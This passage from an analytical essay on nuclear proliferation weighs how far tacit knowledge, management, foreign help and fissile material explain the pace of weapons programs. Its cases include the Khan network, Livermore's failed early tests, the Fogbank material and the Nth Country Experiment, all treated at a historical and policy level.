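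Libya bought more than the other two countries but made the least use of it. In the 1980s it tried to build centrifuges with help from a European expert, but it later told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, that it never got one to work. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200. It received two centrifuges of a better model in 2000 and then ordered 10,000 more of that model, with parts beginning to arrive in December 2002. It also bought a precision machine shop to make and assemble centrifuges itself, and plans for a nuclear weapon, according to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit.

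Libya gave up its program in December 2003. When IAEA inspectors examined the centrifuge parts and the machine shop the following month, they found everything still in its boxes. Braut-Hegghammer describes a program in which even the telephones and photocopiers failed. Expensive laboratory equipment broke and nobody knew how to repair it, and technicians left other equipment unopened because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would damage it. In Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), she adds that some staff stayed away because of the commute or second jobs.

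The unopened boxes are weak evidence for tacit knowledge, because nobody had tried to use what was in them. The largest order had been arriving for only a year. Muammar Gaddafi also may not have wanted a bomb badly enough. Braut-Hegghammer says nuclear weapons were never his main priority, and Montgomery suggests he may have meant the program partly as a bargaining chip. The failure in the 1980s is better evidence, because Libya worked on centrifuges for years with an expert's help, without success.

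Khan's network seems to have understood that drawings and parts were not enough. It supplied manuals for assembling and testing centrifuges, and the IAEA investigated whether Libyans had attended courses that experts held on several continents. Dennis doubts that manuals and courses could have been enough for a whole weapons complex, which Khan had apparently promised to supply ready to run. It is unclear who in Libya could have operated the complex, and Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill. Khan later said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how.

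Iran did try to use what it bought. It told the IAEA that it obtained centrifuge drawings in about 1987, and that until 1997 it concentrated on getting a centrifuge to work. Its engineers came to see that Khan's design was poor, but Montgomery says they could not test the first machine based on a new design until 2009.

North Korea did better with the same supplier. It chose the better of Khan's two main centrifuge models and quickly moved to making the parts itself, probably by 2009. Montgomery accepts that this helped North Korea build a larger stockpile, but notes that its first test, in 2006, used plutonium and did not depend on Khan's centrifuges. Much of the value of Khan's package evidently depended on the buyer's choices and its industry.

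### Hiring the expert

A country that can't learn a skill from documents can try to hire someone who has it. Dennis cites reports, including one from the IAEA in 2011, that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist, Vyacheslav Danilenko, to teach its engineers to make specialised electronics for detonators. Dennis thinks Iran might have managed this alone, so Danilenko's help probably saved it time. His reported role was also narrow. A specialist can teach only his own part of the work, as was true of the British scientists who had been at Los Alamos, so a country that wants to buy all the skill it lacks would need many specialists.

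Hiring of this kind seems to be rare. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would leave for countries that wanted a bomb. Carrigan says this mass exodus never happened, even though Libya, North Korea and Pakistan were building programs at the time. She finds that successful programs almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They sent their own people abroad for training, often under the cover of civilian nuclear power, and brought them home.

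South Africa is her main example. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and Waldo Stumpf, who later led the country's Atomic Energy Board, worked on a reactor program in Germany. Most of this training was in peaceful technology, but it gave South Africa a core of experienced people who could teach others. Khan likewise gained his experience in a European job and took it home.

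The postwar Soviet Union is an exception to Carrigan's rule. It took scientists from Germany and Austria, some of them from detention camps, and put them to work on its nuclear program. Zippe was one of them. Nuclear Engineering International reports that some analysts think the German contribution sped up the Soviet weapons effort by five to ten years. That can't be right for the first Soviet bomb, which came only four years after the war, and Zippe's team was still running endurance tests on its centrifuges in 1952. The centrifuge work mattered more later. Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956, kept improving his design at a German firm, and worked at the University of Virginia from 1958 to 1960. The centrifuge technology that Khan stole from Urenco therefore drew heavily on skill that Zippe had brought to the West from the Soviet Union.

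### Did bad management waste the help?

The political scientist Jacques Hymans instead attributes the failures mainly to how leaders ran their programs. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) reviews his book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* and includes his reply. Hymans points out that all seven states that sought a bomb between the 1940s and the 1960s got one, in an average of seven years. Of the ten that have tried since 1970, only three succeeded, and they took an average of 17 years.

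Explicit knowledge about nuclear weapons became easier to find over this period, so a lack of it can't explain why programs slowed down. Hymans argues that scientists and engineers work well when leaders give them ample resources and control over their own work, and win their commitment, usually through national pride. Leaders tend to do this in countries with strong, rule-bound institutions, and are more likely to interfere where power depends on personal loyalty to a ruler. He expects foreign help to benefit a well-run program greatly and a badly run one much less, and thinks it may even harm the badly run one.

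Hymans gives Yugoslavia as one example of harm. Through the American Atoms for Peace program, which spread civilian nuclear technology, Yugoslav scientists built connections abroad, and many emigrated. When Josip Broz Tito ordered a bomb after India's nuclear test in 1974, the people who could have built it had gone. Hymans contrasts this with China, where he credits the program's chief, Nie Rongzhen, with protecting his staff from Mao Zedong's interference. According to the Carnegie Endowment's review of the book (2013), Nie was free to draw on his staff's professionalism and patriotism.

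Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, points out that the Soviet Union had the second most efficient program in history despite being the kind of state that Hymans expects to fail. Hymans answers that Soviet leaders respected the scientists' autonomy, but that is hard to reconcile with Beria's threats and his use of parallel teams to check one another. Fuhrmann also thinks that Hymans gives too little weight to how badly leaders wanted a bomb. Hymans replies that he studied only states with dedicated weapons programs, and that a leader's strong interest could hurt as well as help, as Mao's did.

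The sharpest disagreement is about Iraq. Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer, says Saddam left his scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they achieved little. He blames the authoritarian style of the chief scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, along with weak industry and too few technical staff. He also asks why the same regime succeeded with missiles and chemical and biological weapons. Hymans answers that political control became suffocating only after Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, took over in 1987.

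Braut-Hegghammer's account of Iraq differs from Hymans's on this point. She says the program was starting to make progress after the reorganisation that brought Kamil in, and that Kamil broke Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help by buying equipment from Germany and elsewhere. On her evidence, the main fault was that Saddam could not find out what his scientists were doing. In 1985 they promised him a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. In 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody would tell him. She thinks this weakness was worse in Libya, because Gaddafi had dismantled most of the state's institutions.

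Bad management and missing tacit knowledge are hard to separate in cases like these, because staff who hide failures from their superiors or blame one another for delays will be slower to rebuild a missing skill by trial and error. Hymans's theory may therefore partly explain why some countries could rebuild missing skills and others could not, but the skills are still necessary.

### Can foreign help slow a program down?

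*Ringing in Proliferation* (Montgomery, 2005) argues that Iran, North Korea and Libya had not been able to cut their development times significantly, because they lacked tacit knowledge. Montgomery's later essay makes the stronger claim that Khan's centrifuges slowed the programs that received them. He argues that a borrowed design may require materials, skills or suppliers that the recipient doesn't have. It can also replace a less ambitious plan that would have suited the country better, as he thinks happened in Pakistan. He adds that buyers who hope for a shortcut may put off learning to make the parts themselves.

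Montgomery also argues that Khan's help made nuclear programs easier to detect. Khan's customers all used the same parts, so an intelligence agency that knew the parts could spot the programs. American and British agencies had penetrated the network so thoroughly that in 2003 they could track a shipment to Libya from the factory to the ship. Montgomery adds that knowing the designs helped in sabotaging Iran's enrichment plant. Some of the harm he attributes to foreign help therefore came from detection rather than a lack of skill, and a recipient that avoided detection would have escaped it.

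Researchers have also studied the question statistically. Hymans says that Montgomery's 2013 chapter "Stop Helping Me", which tested many countries' programs, supports Hymans's view over Fuhrmann's. Fuhrmann found the opposite in *Spreading Temptation*, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. In his analysis, countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons program and more likely to get a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats.

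These findings conflict less than they seem to. Civilian help might lead more countries to start a program, and so produce more bombs overall, without speeding up each program. Montgomery's best evidence comes from states that received enrichment technology after they had decided to try to build a bomb. There have been few such cases. He cites a count of at least 14 transfers of sensitive technology between 1958 and 2002.

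Neither side can easily correct for the fact that countries choose whether to seek help. Montgomery notes that countries that seek help are often the least able to use it. Their programs would probably have been slow anyway, which makes foreign help look more harmful than it was. Fuhrmann's data may have the opposite bias. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to sign civilian agreements, and it may succeed because of its determination. The comparison is hard even for a single country. Pakistan's centrifuges took longer than simpler ones had taken elsewhere, but nobody knows how long Pakistan would have taken without Khan.

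## How much of a weapons laboratory's skill is missing from its own records?

Comparisons between countries rarely show how much documents alone help, because a country that had another's bomb design often also had weaker industry, fewer scientists or worse management. The American weapons laboratories are clearer cases. Their staff had lawful access to the files and the support of American industry, but they still sometimes ran into trouble.

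### Livermore's failed tests

In September 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, with Edward Teller as its founder. Staff with the right clearances could consult the diagrams and data that Los Alamos had built up over nine years. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, Los Alamos treated the newcomers correctly and gave them some technical help, but its staff resented Teller's criticism, which sometimes made working together in person difficult. Few of the recruits had ever designed a weapon. The core of the staff was about forty people from Berkeley who had been studying fusion explosions since 1950. Teller had spent the war working on the idea of a hydrogen bomb and had little to do with the practical side of fission bombs.

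Livermore's first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, were embarrassing failures. The first explosion was so weak that the tower that held the bomb was still standing afterward. Staff tried to pull it down with a Jeep, but photographers from Los Alamos recorded the scene first. The laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test, in April 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955.

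This is weaker evidence that files are not enough than it looks, because Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos. Its first two bombs used a different core material, apparently in the hope of making weapons smaller. The files described how other bombs behaved, which was not enough for an inexperienced team to predict how an untried one would behave. A thief who copied a proven design would not need to make that prediction.

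Other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, though none of those countries had Livermore's access to American files. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against their view. Those countries usually spent years preparing, whereas Livermore held its first test within seven months of opening. Haste and ambition probably explain Livermore's failures at least as well as missing skill does.

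### What designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. To keep to unclassified matters, they asked how people designed weapons but not about the features of any particular weapon.

By the late 1980s designers relied heavily on weapon codes, computer programs that simulate a nuclear explosion. A modern American code had between 100,000 and a million lines. Most of the physics behind it was well established, but the designers said that even the fastest computers needed approximations to predict how a particular bomb would behave. One said it was impossible even to write down all the relevant equations. Another thought the codes explained at most 95 percent of the physical phenomena, and sometimes only half.

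Designers therefore adjusted their codes to fit the results of nuclear tests. They compared a code's predictions with the measurements, used the tests to estimate values that theory could not supply, and did not rely on a new code until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests. Even so, they called a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25 percent of it, and sometimes nobody knew why a code gave the right answer.

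More testing could not remove all of this uncertainty. Instruments placed inside a bomb would stop it from working, so designers mostly measured the combined result of everything that happened during the explosion. Several models could fit that result, and a model that was right about one weapon might be completely wrong about another.

Designers made up the difference with judgement. Experienced ones had a feel for which parts of a code to trust, and for how much a weapon's age, the temperature or manufacturing variations would matter. The interviewees said that a newcomer with a suitable background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Newcomers learned by working beside senior designers, who checked their simulations and their reading of test results. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook, but found that he couldn't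 because it was "too dynamic".

His failure is weaker evidence than it first appears, because "dynamic" suggests that the knowledge kept changing, not that it couldn't be put into words. An incomplete textbook that soon went out of date could still have saved a newcomer or a thief a good deal of time.

Very few people had this judgement. One interviewee put the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s at about fifty, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, and another put it at about seventy. Fialka's Wall Street Journal article, *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How*, gives the example of John Richter, who had 42 warheads to his name when he retired from Los Alamos. China had built and tested 45 by then. One retirement could therefore remove a great deal of experience, but China had also built both atomic and hydrogen bombs with about as many tests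 as a single American designer had behind him.

### What are copied weapon codes worth?

Designers adjusted their weapon codes to fit past tests, so the codes contain some of what they learned from those explosions as well as textbook physics. A thief who copied a code would get this codified part of the laboratories' experience without being able to repeat the tests.

However, the code gives no warning when its results are unreliable. A designer who had seen it fail would know which results to doubt, while a new user might believe a precise answer that was badly wrong. This experience matters most for designs unlike those the code was fitted to. A new user could learn the code's weaknesses by comparing its predictions with nuclear test results, but a country without a weapons program has no test results of its own.

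The question came up in court in the case of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who had worked on weapon codes and copied codes and related files onto portable tapes. In December 1999 the American government charged him with mishandling nuclear secrets, but never with giving them to another country. He pleaded guilty to a single count in September 2000. Stephen Younger, who ran the laboratory's weapons work, testified that the files could change the global strategic balance if they reached the wrong hands together with someone who knew how to use them. Richter, the retired designer, testified for the defence that about 99 percent of the material was already public.

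These two claims can both be true. Almost all the physics in a code can be public, while the values fitted to secret tests, which may be a tiny share of the code, are expensive to obtain. Younger's warning also depended on the user being skilled, so both men could accept that the codes would be worth much less to a beginner.

A beginner also needs these codes less. Los Alamos did the calculations for its first implosion bomb with punched-card machines and a group of women working hand-operated calculators. A modern American code would be most useful to a country that already has designers and test results and wants better weapons. Even that country would have to decide how far to trust a program whose history it didn't know. It could check the code against its own tests, but tests of different weapons might not reveal every weakness.

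### Did the designers exaggerate?

The designers had reasons to stress how much of their skill was missing from the records. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that some of the testimony they use was part of a campaign against a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and that the designers, an elite group whose work was under threat, might have been justifying themselves. Designers who wanted to keep testing could argue that a ban would destroy their judgement, because it came from testing and could not be written down.

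Supporters of a test ban relied on much the same claim. McNamara's *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) notes that since the early 1950s they had argued that a ban would slow the arms race by limiting countries' technical ability to develop new weapons. Both sides therefore had a political reason to believe that weapons skill depends on testing, so their agreement is weak evidence that the designers were right.

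MacKenzie and Spinardi make a second concession that matters more for a country seeking its first bomb. Their interviewees had mostly worked on very refined weapons. Pressure to make these small and light had pushed the designs close to the point where a slight change could make them fail, and everyone agreed that such weapons needed experienced judgement. Larger and simpler bombs leave more room for error, so a designer who needed ten years to master refined weapons might have needed much less time to master simple ones.

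They reply with evidence from the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, which does not depend on what American designers thought of a test ban. But the Soviet and British difficulties were mostly with production, so they are weak evidence about the judgement needed to design an advanced weapon with a computer.

### What happened when testing stopped

The end of American nuclear testing in 1992 provided a partial check on the designers' warnings. *Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002), an anthropologist's study of Los Alamos, describes a form of training that the laboratory lost when the tests stopped. Staff had designed, built and exploded experimental devices in overlapping cycles, each lasting between six months and five years towards the end of the Cold War. Newcomers learned the work by taking part, and senior staff confirmed or corrected their own understanding.

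In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if design and production stopped for about two generations, nuclear weapons could become "uninvented" in a limited sense. The records would survive, but anyone who used them would have to rediscover the tacit knowledge.

The laboratories coped better over the first fourteen years than this might suggest. They replaced testing with computer simulation, smaller experiments and closer study of old test data, at a cost of several billion dollars a year. McNamara judged in 2006 that the weapons programs were "remarkably healthy" even though many of the most experienced people had left. The laboratories were also planning a new warhead that they intended to certify without a nuclear test, but Congress later stopped funding it.

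McNamara concludes that the earlier account of tacit knowledge was too narrow. She treats weapons staff as a community of practice, meaning a group whose members learn by taking part in a common task and come to identify with it. On this view, keeping a skill alive depends on the belief that the work matters as well as on contact between teacher and pupil. The staff she met at Los Alamos from 1997 onwards joked that they were dinosaurs, and one engineer asked her how to "save a dying culture". But the government still wanted nuclear weapons and paid for the laboratories, so new people had a community to join.

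Her account explains why confidence in the weapons survived, but it is weaker evidence that the skill did. The same engineer worried that younger colleagues who had never worked at the Nevada test site might not be able to carry out a test if asked. A laboratory can persuade the government every year that its weapons work, and may well be right, but without test explosions nobody can check its judgement as directly as before.

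The laboratories still treat the loss of knowledge as a problem. A magazine from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes an archive that organises old data for present use, new ways of teaching staff about weapons, and work to adapt computer codes. An outsider who copied the archive would get the data but not the teaching.

### Remaking Fogbank

Keeping old weapons in service meant remaking some of their parts. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. In 2000 the government decided to make more of it to extend the warhead's life. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the responsible agency no longer knew how to make Fogbank. The agency had kept few records of the process when it made the material in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew how to do it had retired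 or left. The old production plant was also gone, and only a small pilot plant remained.

The agency knew this was one of the program's biggest risks. It planned to have a new plant running by March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process before full production. Until the new plant opened, staff would practise in the pilot plant. The new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic building schedule and an argument over safety rules. Work in the pilot plant stopped for lack of money in 2003 and resumed in 2004. Staff learned there that certain techniques greatly affected the material's quality, but they got less practice than planned.

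In March 2007 the agency found problems with its final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, made up of $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready during the delay.

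The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, objected to newspaper coverage that treated the delay as proof of fading expertise. It argued that GAO had documented terrible management, not a lack of technical skill. The dates partly support this, since GAO observed that the plant's late opening matched the warhead's delay almost exactly. But the original plan had set aside two years to relearn a process the country had already used, so better management would have allowed more time for relearning but not made it unnecessary.

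Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a critic of the laboratories, says in *Curating the Stockpile* that supporters of new warheads used the loss of Fogbank to argue that the country could not maintain its old warheads forever. In the group's view, the agency had only needed to give the work some priority. By the agency's own account, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduced, it had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008. That was about a year after it found the bad batches and about eight years after the decision to restart.

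The agency considered an easier substitute in 2000, which might have avoided the problem, but dropped the idea partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The Navy also preferred a material that had already been used in nuclear tests, and the computer models of the time could not show that the substitute would behave in exactly the same way. The end of testing had therefore made it more important to reproduce the old material faithfully, but by then the people who knew how to make it had gone.

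### The impurity nobody had recorded

Los Alamos later explained the problem in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, in an article quoted in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That’s So Secret*. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records and built a modern plant for it. The new Fogbank was purer than the old and lacked an impurity it needed to work as intended. Once staff understood this, they changed the process to restore the impurity. According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history website, newer cleaning methods had been removing it, and the original makers do not seem to have known that it mattered.

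If so, Fogbank's original makers never had the missing knowledge, even as a tacit skill. They made good material only because the old process happened to leave the impurity in, and they could not have demonstrated its role because they were unaware of it. The Russian physicists in Collins's sapphire study at least knew that the grease mattered and could show a visitor how much to use.

The impurity's role in Fogbank can hardly be called tacit knowledge, because nobody knew about it. A skill that people have but can't describe survives as long as they keep practising it, and newcomers can learn it by working beside them. Hiring Fogbank's retired makers might have helped with the techniques that affected its quality, but they could not have explained the impurity. Chemists could find it by comparing new material with old, and then add it to the instructions for anyone to follow.

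A sample of the finished material could therefore be more useful to a thief than the records or one of the original workers, because it contains the impurity whether or not anyone has noticed it.

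## Was it missing skill or missing fissile material that slowed these programs?

Livermore's designers could draw on the American stock of fissile material, but almost every other country had to produce its own before it could test a bomb. Producing it takes years however much a country's engineers know about weapons, so a shortage of fissile material is the main alternative to missing skill as an explanation for slow programs.

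### Five programs compared

The table gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates for the first five countries to test a bomb, and the help each had from earlier weapons programs.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Design documents | People with bomb experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen description of the American bomb | None |
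| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Manual written from memory | Scientists who had been at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known | None in weapon design |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | Shredded but legible Soviet data | Soviet advisers who revealed little |

The French program counts against the idea that documents or experienced people determined how fast programs moved. France had no known design to copy, and the French physicists who had joined the Manhattan Project had worked on fissile material, not weapons. It still took five years, the same as Britain, which had its manual and its Los Alamos veterans. But France started eight years later, when more information was public, and it had a large staff. In 1957 more than 750 people worked on the bomb, not counting those producing plutonium, and the number tripled in two years.

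China took the longest, at nine years. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised it a prototype bomb, but later broke the promise and withdrew its experts in 1960. The Chinese remembered the weapons designers among them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". The Soviet Union was more generous with other help, including a reactor, design data for a uranium enrichment plant, and training for thousands of nuclear engineers. China still had to build an industry almost from nothing. Several hundred thousand people took part, and the government taught tens of thousands of peasants the basics of finding and refining uranium. A lack of experienced bomb designers can therefore explain only part of the time China took.

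The durations also depend on when the counting starts. Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* dates the British and French programs from a year earlier than MacKenzie and Spinardi do, which gives each of them six years. The two sources differ more over South Africa, which took eight years by MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates and five by Hymans's. A start date of 1945 for the Soviet Union leaves out the calculations that Kurchatov's group did during the war. Differences of this size are as large as most estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet program.

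### Why the dates cannot settle the question

A country usually works on its bomb design and its fissile material at the same time, and it can't test a bomb until both are ready. The program therefore lasts as long as the slower task. If the plutonium takes five years, the test date is the same whether the design takes two years or four. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that they can't know how long the design would have taken if the material had been available from the start.

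In the Manhattan Project, producing fissile material was a far bigger job than designing the bomb. The workforce that built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, peaked at 45,000, while Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. In 1945 the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used more electricity than all of Canada had produced during the war.

The cost of the material may also have made the design work look harder than it was. Managers at Los Alamos knew that the plutonium had cost around a billion dollars, so they had no reason to economise on anything that would make the first explosion more likely to succeed. In 18 months the laboratory used more than 20,000 explosive castings in trials and rejected many others. Later programs had the same incentive. They also wanted more than a single crude bomb, and two members of the French program said that its first test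 was meant to provide measurements as well as an explosion. The large design teams and long preparations therefore partly reflect these broader aims and the expense of wasting material.

Urgency and resources differed just as much. The American and Soviet programs had top priority, but the British one did not, and France faced political opposition to having a bomb at all. A determined country with little skill could easily finish before a more skilled country that was in no hurry.

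India comes closest to a case in which fissile material was not the obstacle. According to Hymans, it was the only country that had ready access to separated fissile material when it launched its project, in 1964. Its first test came ten years later. If fissile material were the only obstacle, India should have been quick. The leader of the Indian program reported particular trouble with one component, which suggests practical skill was part of the problem. But India presented its device as a peaceful explosive, and its government may have felt much less pressure than Stalin or Truman did.

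Hymans has another reason to doubt that access to nuclear technology explains the pace. Most countries that began after 1970 had already run at least a research reactor, unlike the first three nuclear powers when they started, yet the later programs were slower. He also finds no clear difference between countries that relied on plutonium and those that relied on uranium. He attributes the slower pace to bad management.

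### Evidence against a strong claim about skill

Livermore's early failures were unusual, since nearly every country's first test worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked into rumours of a failed Indian test before 1974, and an informed source told them that the rumours were false, although the program had run into a serious problem. North Korea was a later exception. Hymans counts its 2006 test as a failure and its 2009 test as the first that was minimally successful. If builders could learn the essential skills only by exploding bombs, many more first tests should have failed. Countries evidently acquired enough skill from calculations and non-nuclear trials during their years of preparation.

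The history of hydrogen bombs also counts against a strong claim about tacit knowledge. The United States took seven years to go from its first fission test to its first hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five and China three; only France, at eight years, took longer than the United States. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge may matter less at this stage. The American designers they interviewed were also more confident in their computer models of the fusion part of a weapon than of the fission part.

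Fissile material can't explain why the others were faster, because the United States had already built its plants by 1945. Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible probably helped them more, since serious doubts about whether the early designs could work had delayed the Americans. This was explicit knowledge that anyone could learn from a newspaper.

Black-boxing has weakened the claim further. By the mid-1990s a buyer could easily get a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s, and some programs derived from the laboratories' codes were on sale. Other specialised equipment was harder to buy, and trying to buy it was likely to attract attention. Despite Iraq's troubles with purchased equipment, MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that black-boxing makes the task easier, and they warn against assuming that the difficulties of the 1940s still apply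 in full.

A group that wanted only one crude bomb might avoid much of the work. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that anyone who obtained fissile material could make such a weapon with ordinary equipment and public knowledge. Edward Teller dismissed the secret bomb built in a garage as a myth. Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, which still held that terrorists with fissile material could succeed but said they would need people with expertise in several fields. It added that anyone could read a description of the procedures, but the work was "most unlikely to proceed smoothly" without someone who had done it before. Nobody is known to have tried this route, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

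### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, American analysts worried about which "Nth country" would be the next to get the bomb. The Livermore laboratory ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a few capable physicists could design one from public information, without any secret documents. The National Security Archive (2025) has published declassified papers on the experiment.

The experiment began in the spring of 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates and knew little about nuclear weapons. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. They could read anything in the open literature, including a great deal published since 1945 on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors, and they had unclassified help with computing. They communicated with the supervising committee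 only in writing, because Livermore wanted to prevent hints from facial expressions and the kind of personal contact that had helped Collins's laser builders.

The team expected to need one year but took almost three, putting in about three person-years of work. They chose an implosion design, partly because it was a more interesting problem, even though they thought the simpler gun type would have been quicker. They finished a draft report in December 1966, and a hypothetical test of the design followed in April 1967.

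Whether the bomb would have worked is still disputed. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, told him it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. Frank also told officials at the time that the experiment had succeeded. Wellerstein (2012), *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, describes how the report attracted a lot of attention in 2003 as an official admission that weapon design had essentially no secrets left.

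Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, were less impressed and called confidence in the size of the explosion "unwarranted". Livermore's own codes, which the team could not use, gave different results for some of the team's figures. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes their critique, which the laboratory included in the original report. It also quotes Wellerstein, who points out that nothing in the report implies that anyone except the young physicists expected the design to work as planned. The government has removed most of the technical content and the main conclusions from the published version, so outsiders can't tell how serious the faults were.

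Even a sound design would have left the practical work undone. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the physicists described each test they wanted in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. Nautilus also mentions a few controlled explosions, but a real program would have had to run every experiment itself and judge whether to believe the results. The Glasgow physicists who tried to measure sapphire found that such judgement took a long time to learn. The physicists designing the bomb also assumed that the country already had laboratories and factories to make the parts.

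When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done what the three men did, Frank suggested that they could not, because Livermore selected its staff strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was fissile material, not know-how. The project's cost estimates support this, with plutonium production as the main expense at about $60 million for the plants and $10 million a year to run them. But the physicists neither produced plutonium nor manufactured a bomb, so their experience can't show which would have been harder. They did show that a lack of published physics was unlikely to stop a country that had a few very good physicists. Wellerstein makes a similar point in Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes* and adds that any modern desktop computer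 would outperform the machines the team used.

The result makes a stolen design look less valuable, whichever explanation is right. If three people could produce a plausible design from library books in three years, a thief who stole one would save a modest amount of labour. The thief would gain more from knowing that the design had already worked. The Livermore team never had that assurance, and Khariton valued it enough to set his own design aside. Frank told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer.

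### Kemp's survey of centrifuge programs

Skill and fissile material are not entirely separate explanations, since a country may be short of the material because it lacks people who know how to make it. Iran had little enriched uranium in the early years of its program largely because its engineers could not keep their centrifuges running.

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines how serious this obstacle is. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineering professor at MIT and former State Department adviser, studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, using formerly secret American and British government studies. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the work covered 21 programs and included an analysis of what the machines require and interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

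Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* puts the count at 13 states out of 20. Kemp argues that technology was once a barrier but stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s and its requirements have not changed, while ordinary manufacturing has improved almost everywhere. He thinks nearly any state could now build one without foreign help or export-controlled parts.

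If a dozen or more countries could build centrifuges with small teams and modest equipment, they must have been able to acquire the missing skill fairly easily. That seriously challenges a strong claim about tacit knowledge. It equally challenges the expectation that fissile material will remain the main obstacle, since building a working centrifuge is the hard part of one route to that material.

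Kemp's count has limits, though. Building a suitable centrifuge is easier than running a large plant, and Hymans stresses how hard it is to keep many centrifuges spinning together for months. A country with a suitable centrifuge is also still far from having a bomb, and countries on Kemp's list such as Italy and Sweden never built one. The technical directors may also have had some reason to play down the outside help they received.

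LobeLog's article agrees with Kemp that governments should rely less on restricting technology and more on influencing why states want a bomb. Montgomery is more sceptical that technical progress is decisive, and argues that new technologies do not by themselves help or hinder proliferation. Hymans had already attacked the general idea that bombs were becoming easier to build. He quotes two veterans of the American Atomic Energy Commission, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, who thought a well-industrialised country could build one in under three years, and contrasts their estimate with the slow record of programs begun since 1970.

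Kemp and Hymans counted different sets of countries. Hymans's figures cover countries that set out to build a weapon, many of which had weak institutions. Kemp's include well-organised countries that wanted centrifuges and may never have intended to build a bomb, so they naturally look more capable. Kemp also accepts that running a research and development program is still hard, and names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries whose institutions held them back. He thinks weak institutions will stop only a few future programs, whereas Hymans treats bad management as the main reason for the slowdown.

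Kemp would keep export controls. He thinks they are useful against better centrifuges and other ways of producing fissile material, and that they can add to the difficulties of a badly run program.

### Where the skilled people came from

To rebuild missing skills, programs needed staff who could learn them. Most trained their own citizens, often abroad, as South Africa did. Carrigan sees the same pattern in Britain, France and China in the 1950s and later in Pakistan, India, Iraq and Iran. She argues that Western governments overlooked it after the Cold War because they were watching for scientists leaving Russia rather than trainees arriving there. By 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

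Civilian training is useful because building a bomb draws on many ordinary skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that reactor designers and weapon designers both have to predict how neutrons will behave, using a similar mixture of theory, experiment and computer modelling. Reactor staff also learn to handle radioactive metals. Other skills come from work on conventional weapons. Khariton had studied explosives during the war, and James Tuck, a British scientist who made an important contribution to the Los Alamos implosion design, had worked on armour-piercing charges.

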